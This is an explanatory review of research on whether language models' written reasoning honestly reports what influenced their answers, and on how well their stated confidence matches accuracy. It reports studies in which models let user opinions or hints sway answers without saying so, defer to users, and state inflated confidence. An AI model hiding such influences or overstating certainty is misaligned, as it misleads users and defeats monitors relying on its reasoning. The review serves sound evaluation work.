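In one of their settings, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. If we assume a false-alarm rate of 3% both before and after training, the score rises from 34% (√(0.12 × 0.97)) to 92% (√(0.87 × 0.97)).

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If cues change 22% of a model's answers, a monitor that never predicts a change is right 78% of the time and useless. Its G-mean is zero because its recall is zero. A monitor that always predicts a change also gets zero. Mehta's instruction would fare poorly under such a formula: mentions in 100% of trials with cues and 68.2% of trials without them would give √(1.00 × 0.318), or 56%. (That comparison is loose, since Mehta's figures are about mentioning cues and not about their effects.)

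Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, four different instructions:

- start from general principles and apply them to the question;
- give an exhaustive account of the reasoning;
- be faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, leaving out nothing that mattered and including nothing untrue;
- expect a test, in which another model will use the reasoning to predict the answer to a changed question.

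The last instruction listed the possible changes to the question: adding or removing evidence, altering what the user says about the question, or changing whether it offers hints. Of the four instructions, this one raised G-mean the most, by 11.1 points over the ordinary prompt, compared with 35.9 points for training.

The prompt probably works partly because its description of the test directs the model to the user's comments and to hints, which is where the cues were. "Leave nothing out," by contrast, applies equally to every word in the question and everything the model knows. The task is also more concrete, because the model has to decide only what a reader would need in order to predict its next answer, not what its "true reasoning" is. Hase and Potts conclude that models can already detect, to some extent, when a cue has decided their answer.

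A prompt can make an explanation more faithful only to some extent. To report a cue's effect correctly, the model needs the answer it would have given without the cue. A prompt can't supply that answer, and the model receives only the version of the question with the cue. Training compares the model's answers with and without the cue many times and corrects the explanation each time.

The ordinary prompt included an instruction to make sure that the reasoning supported the final answer, which is nearly a request for a one-sided justification. This may have lowered the baseline. But the description of the test ended with the same sentence, so the instruction can't explain why the description worked better than the ordinary prompt.

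The researchers couldn't run the same comparison on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, because instructions hardly change how it reasons. Instead, they varied its reasoning effort between low, medium and high. G-mean stayed roughly flat, and training beat the best setting by about 35 points.

### What training adds

The training method works as follows.

1. The model answers each question with and without a cue.
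2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the other version. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
3. An untrained copy of the model rewrites the unfaithful reasoning to state the cue's effect openly. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the second model predicts correctly.
4. The researchers train the model to write more like the faithful texts and less like the unfaithful ones, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

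This raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions covering logic, ethics and law. A monitor given only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning text.

One question came from someone who asked whether eating their husband's last donut was really a big deal and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned this opinion in passing and then argued that eating the donut was only a minor offense. (Hase and Potts write that this text doesn't mention the opinion, but it does.) After training, the model judged the act unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Both texts mention the user's view, so both would pass a keyword count, but only the second would let a reader predict the model's answer when that view is absent.

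The trained model still gives in to the user. The method rewards it for reporting that it gave in, not for resisting. Accuracy on questions without cues usually changed by only a point or two.

The improvement may come partly from a change in how the model reasons, as well as from better reporting. When a model writes out its own answer before deferring, its decision may come to depend on what it has written. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found signs of this in a different experiment, on arithmetic problems with hints. Four training methods made a model mention the hint much more often and also made its answers depend more on the written reasoning. Either change is fine for a reader, since both make the explanation more faithful.

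The model learns a fairly narrow skill, though. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary changes to a question, such as swapping "most" for "least". Predictions of the model's answers improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions they improved because the answers became more consistent, not because the reasoning became more informative. Training on cues didn't carry over to these ordinary changes. Training Qwen3-235B on cues that argue against an option raised G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option.

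A further experiment reversed the usual setup. The model explained its answer to a question without a cue, and the monitor had to predict its answer to a version with one. The trained model responded by stating how it would treat a cue, but it had to guess which of six kinds to discuss. An explanation can't cover every possible influence, so it helps to tell the model which one the reader cares about.

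A buyer who uses a commercial model through a chat window can't retrain it, but researchers with an open model can run a small version of the experiment cheaply. Hase and Potts put the cost at $6.25 and the time at about two and a half hours. They report that G-mean rose from 47% to 82% on the smaller gpt-oss-20b in a single run.

### Is faithfulness a property of the model?

Basu and Chakraborty go further and write that "Faithfulness cannot be prompted into existence." They base this on a test of two prompts, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 100 reviews as positive or negative. As in their main experiment, they measured necessity by removing one step at a time.

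One prompt asked the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Necessity was 15.4% with this prompt and 14.1% with the standard one. The researchers conclude that the model wrote about the importance of its steps without making them any more important. The other prompt asked the model to go through the signs of sentiment one by one. Necessity was 20.6%, compared with 11.9% for the standard prompt, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

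These results are a poor basis for a general claim. The standard prompt's necessity differed by 2.2 points between the two trials, so the 1.3-point gain is too small to interpret in either direction. The 8.7-point gain exceeds the 5 points that the researchers allow for ordinary variation between prompts. They dismiss it because the model still didn't become what they call a genuine reasoner, which is a different and much higher standard.

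The share of steps that matter is also hard to compare between texts of different lengths. The request for reasons raised the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6. Multiplying each average by its necessity score suggests that about 2.7 steps per text mattered, up from 1.7. The researchers' combined score of necessity and sufficiency nearly tripled but stayed close to zero, going from 0.006 to 0.017, because single steps became less likely to reveal the answer on their own.

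The second prompt may have raised necessity by making the model less confident, rather than by making its explanations more faithful. If breaking the review into separate signs lowered the model's confidence in its answer, removing any one sign would be more likely to change that answer.

The task also gave the prompts little chance to help, because necessity tends to be low on easy reviews. Switching to reviews with conflicting clues raised this model's necessity by 20 points, more than either prompt did. A test of two prompts on one model and 100 easy reviews can show only that those prompts did little in that setting. The researchers partly acknowledge this in their limitations, where they note that different prompts might elicit different behavior.

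*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that changing the role a prompt assigned to Qwen3-32B made no significant difference to how much its explanations helped other models predict its answers. The researchers tested three versions of their prompts, which differed only in the assigned role, on three of their datasets. For the heart disease questions, for example, the model was a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The normalized gain was 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%. None of the versions asked for faithfulness, so the result shows that the measure is stable across these roles, but not whether an instruction to be faithful would work.

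More reasoning effort didn't help much in that study either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations became slightly more informative from the lowest setting to the highest, while GPT-5.2's showed no trend.

The same paper reports a more encouraging result. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the raw chain of thought did, even though the explanation averaged 135 words and the chain of thought averaged 722. The researchers suggest this is because the prompt for the explanation explicitly asks for the important features. The shorter text may also be easier to use.

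### Splitting the question, or cutting it down

Researchers can change what the model sees instead of asking it to be honest. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that models reasoned more faithfully when they answered smaller questions in separate conversations, a method called decomposition. A cue in the original question is then less likely to affect the smaller answers unnoticed.

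The models in that study are long out of date, but *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tests its own version of the method on newer ones. The paper points out that the model still reads the whole question when it decides which smaller questions to ask, so a hidden influence can affect that choice. The same is true of a related method in which the model writes its reasoning as a program and a computer runs it. The answer has to follow from the program, but something unmentioned may have affected which program the model wrote.

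Luo and colleagues propose a more drastic remedy, which they call a removal wrapper. It makes the answer fit the explanation, rather than the reverse. The model first answers and explains as usual. A helper model then lists the pieces of information in the question and deletes those the explanation doesn't cite as reasons for the answer. Finally, the first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation.

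They illustrate the problem with an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose the better of two candidates for a nursing job. It chose the woman, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. If the wrapper had deleted the genders, they could not have affected the final choice.

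For their main test, they used 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. They changed each piece of information in turn and measured how far the answers shifted. Then they calculated the correlation between those shifts and how often the explanations cited each piece, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | No instruction | Asked to cite exactly what influenced it | Decomposition | Removal wrapper | Decomposition and wrapper |
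| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Decomposition did better than the plain request for every model, so the direction of the 2023 finding seems right. But most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. On the other measure, whether explanations helped to predict answers, both Qwen models did slightly better with decomposition and Gemma did worse.

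The two methods deal with different faults. For Qwen3.5-27B, the wrapper cut the number of influences that the explanations left out from 12 to 6, while decomposition didn't reduce that number. Using both together did best at avoiding reasons that had no real effect, cutting them from 25 to 12. The wrapper depends on a model giving the same reasons each time. Qwen3.5-9B often didn't, so the wrapper deleted different details on each run and created about as many hidden influences as it removed.

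### Improving the explanation by trial and error

A computer can also search for a better explanation or prompt if it has a way to score each one. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases such a search on a test that adds the opposite of an explanation to the question and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the question is whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and a model answers no because similar poles repel. The test adds a statement that similar poles attract. If the answer changes to yes, the explanation counts as faithful.

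In an early version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 wrote explanations for the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. For up to 20 rounds, the explainer received its earlier attempts with their scores and generated a new one intended to score higher. A similar loop rewrote the prompt used to request the explanation. Scores rose on all three sets of questions, and the improved prompts also scored higher than the human-written one on two new, similar sets.

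The score probably doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose the buyer's praise led the model to choose B, but the explanation says that B is more punctual. The test would add a statement that B is less punctual than A. A sensible model would then switch to A, and the false explanation would get the top score. The score shows whether contradicting a claim changes the model's answer, which isn't evidence that the claim produced the original answer. Twenty rounds of optimization could merely find claims whose opposites tend to change the answer.

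The researchers also found that the improved explanations were closer to reference explanations for the same questions. This is evidence that their content was good, but little evidence of what drove the answer. In the early version, a different model wrote the explanations, so they weren't self-explanations.

The search could work with a better score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests using GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically, to find prompts that make explanations more faithful. Scoring prompts by how well the explanations predict the model's answers to changed questions would avoid the problem in the punctuality example, as long as some of those questions remove the buyer's praise.

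### Does it help to name the influence?

These experiments fit the rule of thumb that a prompt should name the specific influence of concern, because a general appeal for honesty does little. They support the claim about general appeals reasonably well. In Mehta's experiment, telling the model it was being observed had almost no effect on average. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, asking the model to cite exactly what influenced its answer produced a gain of 0.01 to 0.04. In Hase and Potts's comparison, a full definition of faithfulness did worse than a description of the test.

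The first half needs more care, because the effect of naming an influence can depend on what the prompt asks the model to do about it. Luo and colleagues also gave models factual questions in which the user expressed an opinion about the answer, and told them to ignore any such opinion and decide on the evidence alone. The opinions then swayed the answers less, and the match between real and stated influences improved from 0.27 to 0.48 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.57 for Gemma-4-12B.

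But when an opinion still changed the answer, the models almost never cited it in their explanations. The rate at which they did so, adjusted for chance on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.23 to 0.02 for Qwen and from 0.12 to zero for Gemma. This is unsurprising, since a model that has just been told to ignore an opinion is unlikely to cite it as a reason. If the buyer adds "ignore the fact that I liked B", the recommendation will probably be fairer, but an explanation that doesn't mention the remark will be even weaker evidence that the remark had no effect.

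Asking the model to report the influence has the opposite problem. Mehta's instruction produced many mentions, an unknown number of false reports and, apparently, more answers that followed the cue. It named a whole category of things to look for, which may have encouraged models to find something. A question about one particular remark might cause fewer false reports, but none of these studies tested that. The fairest test would compare a specific request with a general one on the same questions and models, include questions where the remark is absent or makes no difference, and credit only correct reports of its effect. Hase and Potts came closest, but their prompt describing the test also differed in length from the other prompts and, unlike them, announced that there would be a test.

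To try this, a buyer could ask, "I mentioned that I liked supplier B. Which supplier would you recommend if I hadn't, and why?" This asks the model how the remark affected its recommendation, rather than asking it to mention the remark. The buyer can check the reply by deleting the remark and asking again in a new conversation. If the remark shouldn't count at all, deleting it is also the best way to get the recommendation. In the experiment with users' opinions, removing the parts of the question that weren't given as reasons in the explanation brought the match to 0.87 for Qwen and 0.92 for Gemma, well above the match when the models were told to ignore those parts.

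## What happens when a prompt asks for confidence as a number?

The supplier template ended with the line "Fairly sure that B would be acceptable", which is too vague to check. A number can replace "fairly sure". To replace "acceptable", the buyer has to ask about something that will turn out true or false, such as whether B will deliver the next order on time. If the model answers yes with 90% confidence, and the buyer keeps a record of many such answers, the record will show how often "90%" comes true. (The number refers to the answer, not to the explanation, and doubts written in ordinary sentences need other measures.)

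### Ways of asking

Researchers have tried at least five forms of the request, shown here for the delivery question.

| Method | Sample instruction | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | "Answer yes or no, then give your confidence from 0 to 100." | Yes, 90 |
| Fixed verbal scale | "Rate your confidence on this scale, from 'very low' to 'very high'." | High |
| Probability of "true" | "Proposed answer: yes. Is this answer true or false?" | The model gives "true" a probability of 0.87 as its next token |
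| Several candidates | "Give your best guesses at the delivery date, with a probability for each." | Monday 60%, Tuesday 25%, later 15% |
| Confidence after each step | "Break the question into steps and give your confidence in each." | B has the goods in stock: 95%. The carrier will be punctual: 80%. |

Researchers have to convert the words of a verbal scale into numbers before scoring them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaced seven options evenly from 0 to 1, so "high" counted as 0.83 and "very high" as complete certainty. This overstates the confidence of a model that uses "very high" for anything above 90%.

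A program reads the probability of "true" from the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, not from the text it writes, and a chat window doesn't show those probabilities. When the model states its confidence after each step, the reader can check whether the numbers are consistent. For example, if an order can arrive on time only when two steps both hold, and the model is 80% confident in the less certain one, its final confidence shouldn't exceed 80%.

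The choice among these forms may matter little for reasoning models. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared four prompts: a direct request, a step-by-step request, a request for confidence after each step, and a request for five guesses with probabilities. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all from around the start of 2025. On average, the prompt hardly affected calibration or accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the models' built-in reasoning.

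### Scoring the numbers

Suppose the model answers ten questions with 90% confidence each and gets six right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence into bins, often ten of equal width. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

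All ten answers fall into one bin here, so ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30.

The Brier score treats each answer separately. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between that value and the stated confidence. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81, so

Brier score = (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33

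Zero is a perfect result on both. Ten answers are a small sample, but they can show a gap this large. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting six or fewer right would be only about 1%.

Neither score directly measures whether the numbers help a reader pick out the wrong answers. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The next table shows the scores for three sets of confidence numbers for the same ten answers.

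| Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second row shows the calibrated but uninformative model that Yona and colleagues describe. Its ECE is lower than that of the far more useful model in the third row, so a claim that a prompt improves calibration needs a second measure alongside ECE.

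### Early results

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues outline the history. In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy well. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that this training might not be necessary. When they asked models tuned to follow instructions for their confidence, the stated numbers were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence tends to be too high, and suggested that models may be imitating how people express certainty.

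Later comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities, which users of a chat window cannot see, had mixed results. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on math problems and found that stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.15 to 0.36 against 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities. But in Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across four models that answered without reasoning first, their AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Kumaran had rescaled the token probabilities using other questions with known answers, though this kind of rescaling would improve ECE more than AUROC.

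Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this training, measuring confidence from token probabilities. The training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.13. Putting the question in chat format added only another 0.03 to ECE.

### Confidence in its own answers

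People usually ask a model for its confidence after it has answered, when the conversation already shows the answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this inflates the number. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and presented each of the four options once as the model's earlier reply and once in the user's message as the answer to the question. Each time, they asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

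The test covered two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and was later repeated on GPT-5.2. The table shows how much confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) rose when the option appeared as the model's own reply.

| Way of asking | Six open models: confidence | Six open models: ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence | GPT-5.2: ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points | +0.087 |
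| Verbal scale | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points | +0.113 |
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points | +0.077 |

The size of the effect varied a lot. When models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3 model but only 1.5 for the larger Llama. The researchers suggest that a model in effect treats an answer it has already given as well founded. They recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence.

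The multiple-choice test somewhat overstates the benefit of this remedy. Three of every four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the numbers would have reduced the error. The percentage prompts also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". But the remedy also worked on questions without options, where the models judged answers they had generated. Using percentages, it lowered ECE by an average of 0.080 on school math, 0.063 on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.148 on MMLU with the options removed.

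Asking for a number doesn't remove the overconfidence. A model's confidence in four options, only one of which can be right, should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own replies, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the question was asked. When they appeared in the user's message, it still averaged between 135% and 243%.

To try this, the buyer can open a new conversation, paste in the delivery question and the proposed answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The buyer shouldn't add "I think so too", because the user's message in the experiment contained the answer but no sign that the user believed it. The result therefore doesn't show that models discount a user's opinion.

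### Does reasoning first help?

Three studies that differ in almost every respect appear to disagree about whether a model gives a better number after working through a question, which could expose a weak point. Mei and colleagues report that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, report that calibration was worst after a little reasoning and best after a lot. Kumaran argues that stated confidence mainly reflects something other than correctness, whether or not the model reasons first.

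| Study | Models | Questions | What the researchers varied | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | Five standard sets, from school science to graduate-level science | The amount of reasoning, through a setting | ECE |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 trick questions | The amount of reasoning, through the prompt | Average confidence minus accuracy, and ECE |
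| Kumaran | Four reasoning models and four others | Four sets, from short factual questions to expert-level problems | The outcome that confidence had to predict | AUROC |

Mei and colleagues' results are more positive than their headline suggests. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. This makes sense, since more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

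The researchers also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. Average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. Extra reasoning therefore made the models more confident in the mistakes it failed to correct, where a reader most needs a low number.

Hiremath and Hiremath used questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a frog climbs three meters up a ten-meter wall each day and slides back two each night. It gets out on day 8, but many people say day 10. The researchers used four versions of the prompt to request different amounts of reasoning, then asked for confidence from 0 to 1 in a follow-up message. Each version's average confidence equals its accuracy plus the reported gap between the two.

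| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Structured steps | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest without any reasoning, although according to the paper's subtitle, chain-of-thought reasoning induces overconfidence. Confidence was close to the maximum throughout, so changes in the gap came mainly from changes in accuracy.

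The claim that calibration was worst after brief reasoning rests on the paper's ECE figures: 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with two or three sentences, and 0.015 with the most reasoning. These figures can't be right if they describe the same answers as the gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE averages the size of the gap in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, which was 0.493 with no reasoning.

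The gaps are also uncertain because only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and number. The researchers note that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure. They estimate that each prompt had about 40 to 50 usable responses, so the drop in accuracy with structured steps amounts to roughly four answers.

Both experiments fit the same explanation. Models start with high confidence, and reasoning improves calibration when it makes more answers correct, but it does little to lower the stated confidence in answers that stay wrong.

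### Asking a model to inspect the reasoning

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it how likely the answer was to be correct, without letting it change the answer. In a neutral version of the prompt, they told the copy to reason about its uncertainty. In two stricter versions, they told it to look for flaws, and only one of these included the original confidence figure.

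The neutral version slightly raised ECE on average. The requests to find flaws lowered it for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, most clearly on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence scores between 90% and 95% almost doubled. This is odd given the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, because a fresh copy should not be biased toward the answer. Perhaps a long, fluent argument raises the copy's confidence when a bare answer would not. If so, a buyer who wants a second number should paste in only the question and the answer, but no study here compared this with pasting in the full argument.

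### What does a high number predict?

Kumaran's experiment suggests why it is so hard to get a model to state low confidence in wrong answers. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told about the choice that would follow. It then saw its answer again and had to either give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence predicted both the model's choice and the correctness of its answer.

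A model's stated confidence, such as "90% sure", predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision to stand by the answer than for correctness. The difference was about the same for reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, as for models that answered directly.

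This kind of difference could arise trivially. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with the token probabilities, which predicted correctness better. In models that answered directly, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a typical AUROC of 0.64 on the verbal scale, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence contains more than a noisy estimate of correctness. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because their token probabilities often predict correctness no better than the stated number does.

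### How much does the wording matter?

Small changes to an instruction's wording seem to have little effect on stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer's meaning stayed the same across versions, stated confidence typically varied by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

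Unfortunately, the stated confidence was almost as steady when the answer changed. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence given to answers with different meanings. After allowing for ordinary variation between equivalent answers, the difference averaged 3 points on one set of questions and 7 on another. When they used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence, the differences were 18 and 25 points. If the model predicts in one conversation that B will be late and in the next that B will be on time, it may well give about 90% confidence both times.

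Confidence numbers can score well on calibration even if they don't depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a scorer that based its confidence only on the true difficulty of each question. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83 because it gave low numbers to hard questions. But it gave every answer to a question the same number, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

Wording that hints at the desired number has a much larger effect. Miao and Ungar wrote 11 versions of a request for confidence, meant to elicit anything from great doubt to near certainty. On many questions, the same model's stated confidence went from below 25% to above 75% depending on the version. A buyer who writes "be careful not to overstate your confidence" will probably get a lower number, but that doesn't show that the model has found a reason for doubt.

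The choice of scale also affects the confidence ratings models give. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models and found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all ratings on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Models still favored round numbers on scales with irregular limits, so the habit doesn't depend on the scale ending at 100. Asking for a number out of 20 is an easy change to try, though Dai and Wang limit the result to the models, questions and prompts they tested.

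### Do models hold a better estimate than the one they state?

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look there for an estimate of its accuracy that doesn't appear in its output. Miao and Ungar did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured each model's success rate on every question over 50 attempts. Then they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict that rate from activations recorded between the model reading the question and starting to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured success rate.

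A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe is a direction in the model's activation space, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). The models therefore made very little use of the signal that predicted their success when they stated their confidence. When the researchers altered the activations to move each stated number toward the first probe's estimate, ECE on math problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

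Miao and Ungar conclude that a model's activations contain information about how likely it is to be right, which its stated confidence fails to reflect. A more cautious reading is that the activations show how hard the question is. The probe reads them before the model answers, so it can't distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same question.

Kumaran examined Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, when such a difference could appear. The directions for correctness and for the later decision to stand by the answer were again almost at right angles. A probe for the decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as the stated confidence and token probabilities combined. Both studies therefore found an accuracy signal separate from the one behind the stated number, though in Gemma 4 it added little to what the model's outputs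 already provided.

Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect", in which the two directions oppose each other when a model solves a problem and rates its confidence together. Their combined prompt asks for the number before the solution, so the written solution can't have influenced the number. The effect therefore doesn't show that a model shouldn't reason before it gives a number.

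### Training a model to state better numbers

Training can reward a model for good numbers directly, usually with a version of the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of *c*, its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + 0.4 × *c*<sup>2</sup>

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the model's average penalty is 0.33 if it states 90% confidence and 0.24 if it states 60%. Stating the true chance always gives the lowest average penalty.

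*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) applies this penalty twice in each response. The model states one confidence number before it reasons and another after it answers. Training compares the first with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the second with whether this answer is right. A separate reward for correct answers stops the model from earning credit by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

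The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on math problems. The table shows the ECE of the confidence number each model gave after its answer.

| Questions | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math, like the training problems | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
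| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

On the math problems, AUROC also rose, from 0.644 to 0.806 for the smaller model and from 0.609 to 0.797 for the larger one. Training that rewarded only correct answers didn't help, leaving ECE at 0.211 and 0.162. Accuracy was 1 to 2 points lower with CALIBER than with that training.

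These gains are larger and more consistent than those from the prompts above, though nobody has compared the two approaches on the same models and questions. But on SimpleQA, the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly and were still far too confident. On the three sets unlike the training problems, the smaller model raised its stated confidence by an average of only 5 points after a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 after a wrong one, so the number still mostly reflected its first impression of the question.

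The habit of giving high numbers makes this training harder. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so it can seldom reward low ones. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty like the one above, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

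Their remedy is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidence numbers before reinforcement learning begins. Each number is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. The researchers report better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers with all five training methods they tried.

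The buyer can still correct a model's numbers without training the model, by using the record of its past answers. If delivery predictions made with 90% confidence have come true 60% of the time, the buyer can treat the next "90%" as 60%. The correction might not hold for questions about price or quality. It also doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so if the model gives 90% to right and wrong predictions alike, the buyer still won't know which ones to doubt.

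## Do a model's words of doubt match its own uncertainty?

Most replies express doubt in words such as "should probably" rather than in numbers. Under the standard called faithful uncertainty, those words should match the model's intrinsic confidence. To check whether they do, researchers first have to put a number on both the words and the confidence.

### Scoring one answer

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge to split each answer into claims. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two claims, one about his job and one about his year of birth.

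The judge then rates each claim's decisiveness, meaning how certain it sounds, from 0 to 1. To check these ratings, the researchers put common hedges into 300 answers and compared the judge's scores with people's ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67, up from 0.21 with an earlier scoring method. The judge's ratings are probably accurate enough for comparing averages, but any single rating could be far from how people would rate it.

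To estimate intrinsic confidence, the researchers collect 20 more answers to the same question. The judge decides whether each one supports the claim (1 point), contradicts it (0 points) or does neither (half a point), and the average is the model's confidence in the claim. The score for the whole answer is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence| over all claims

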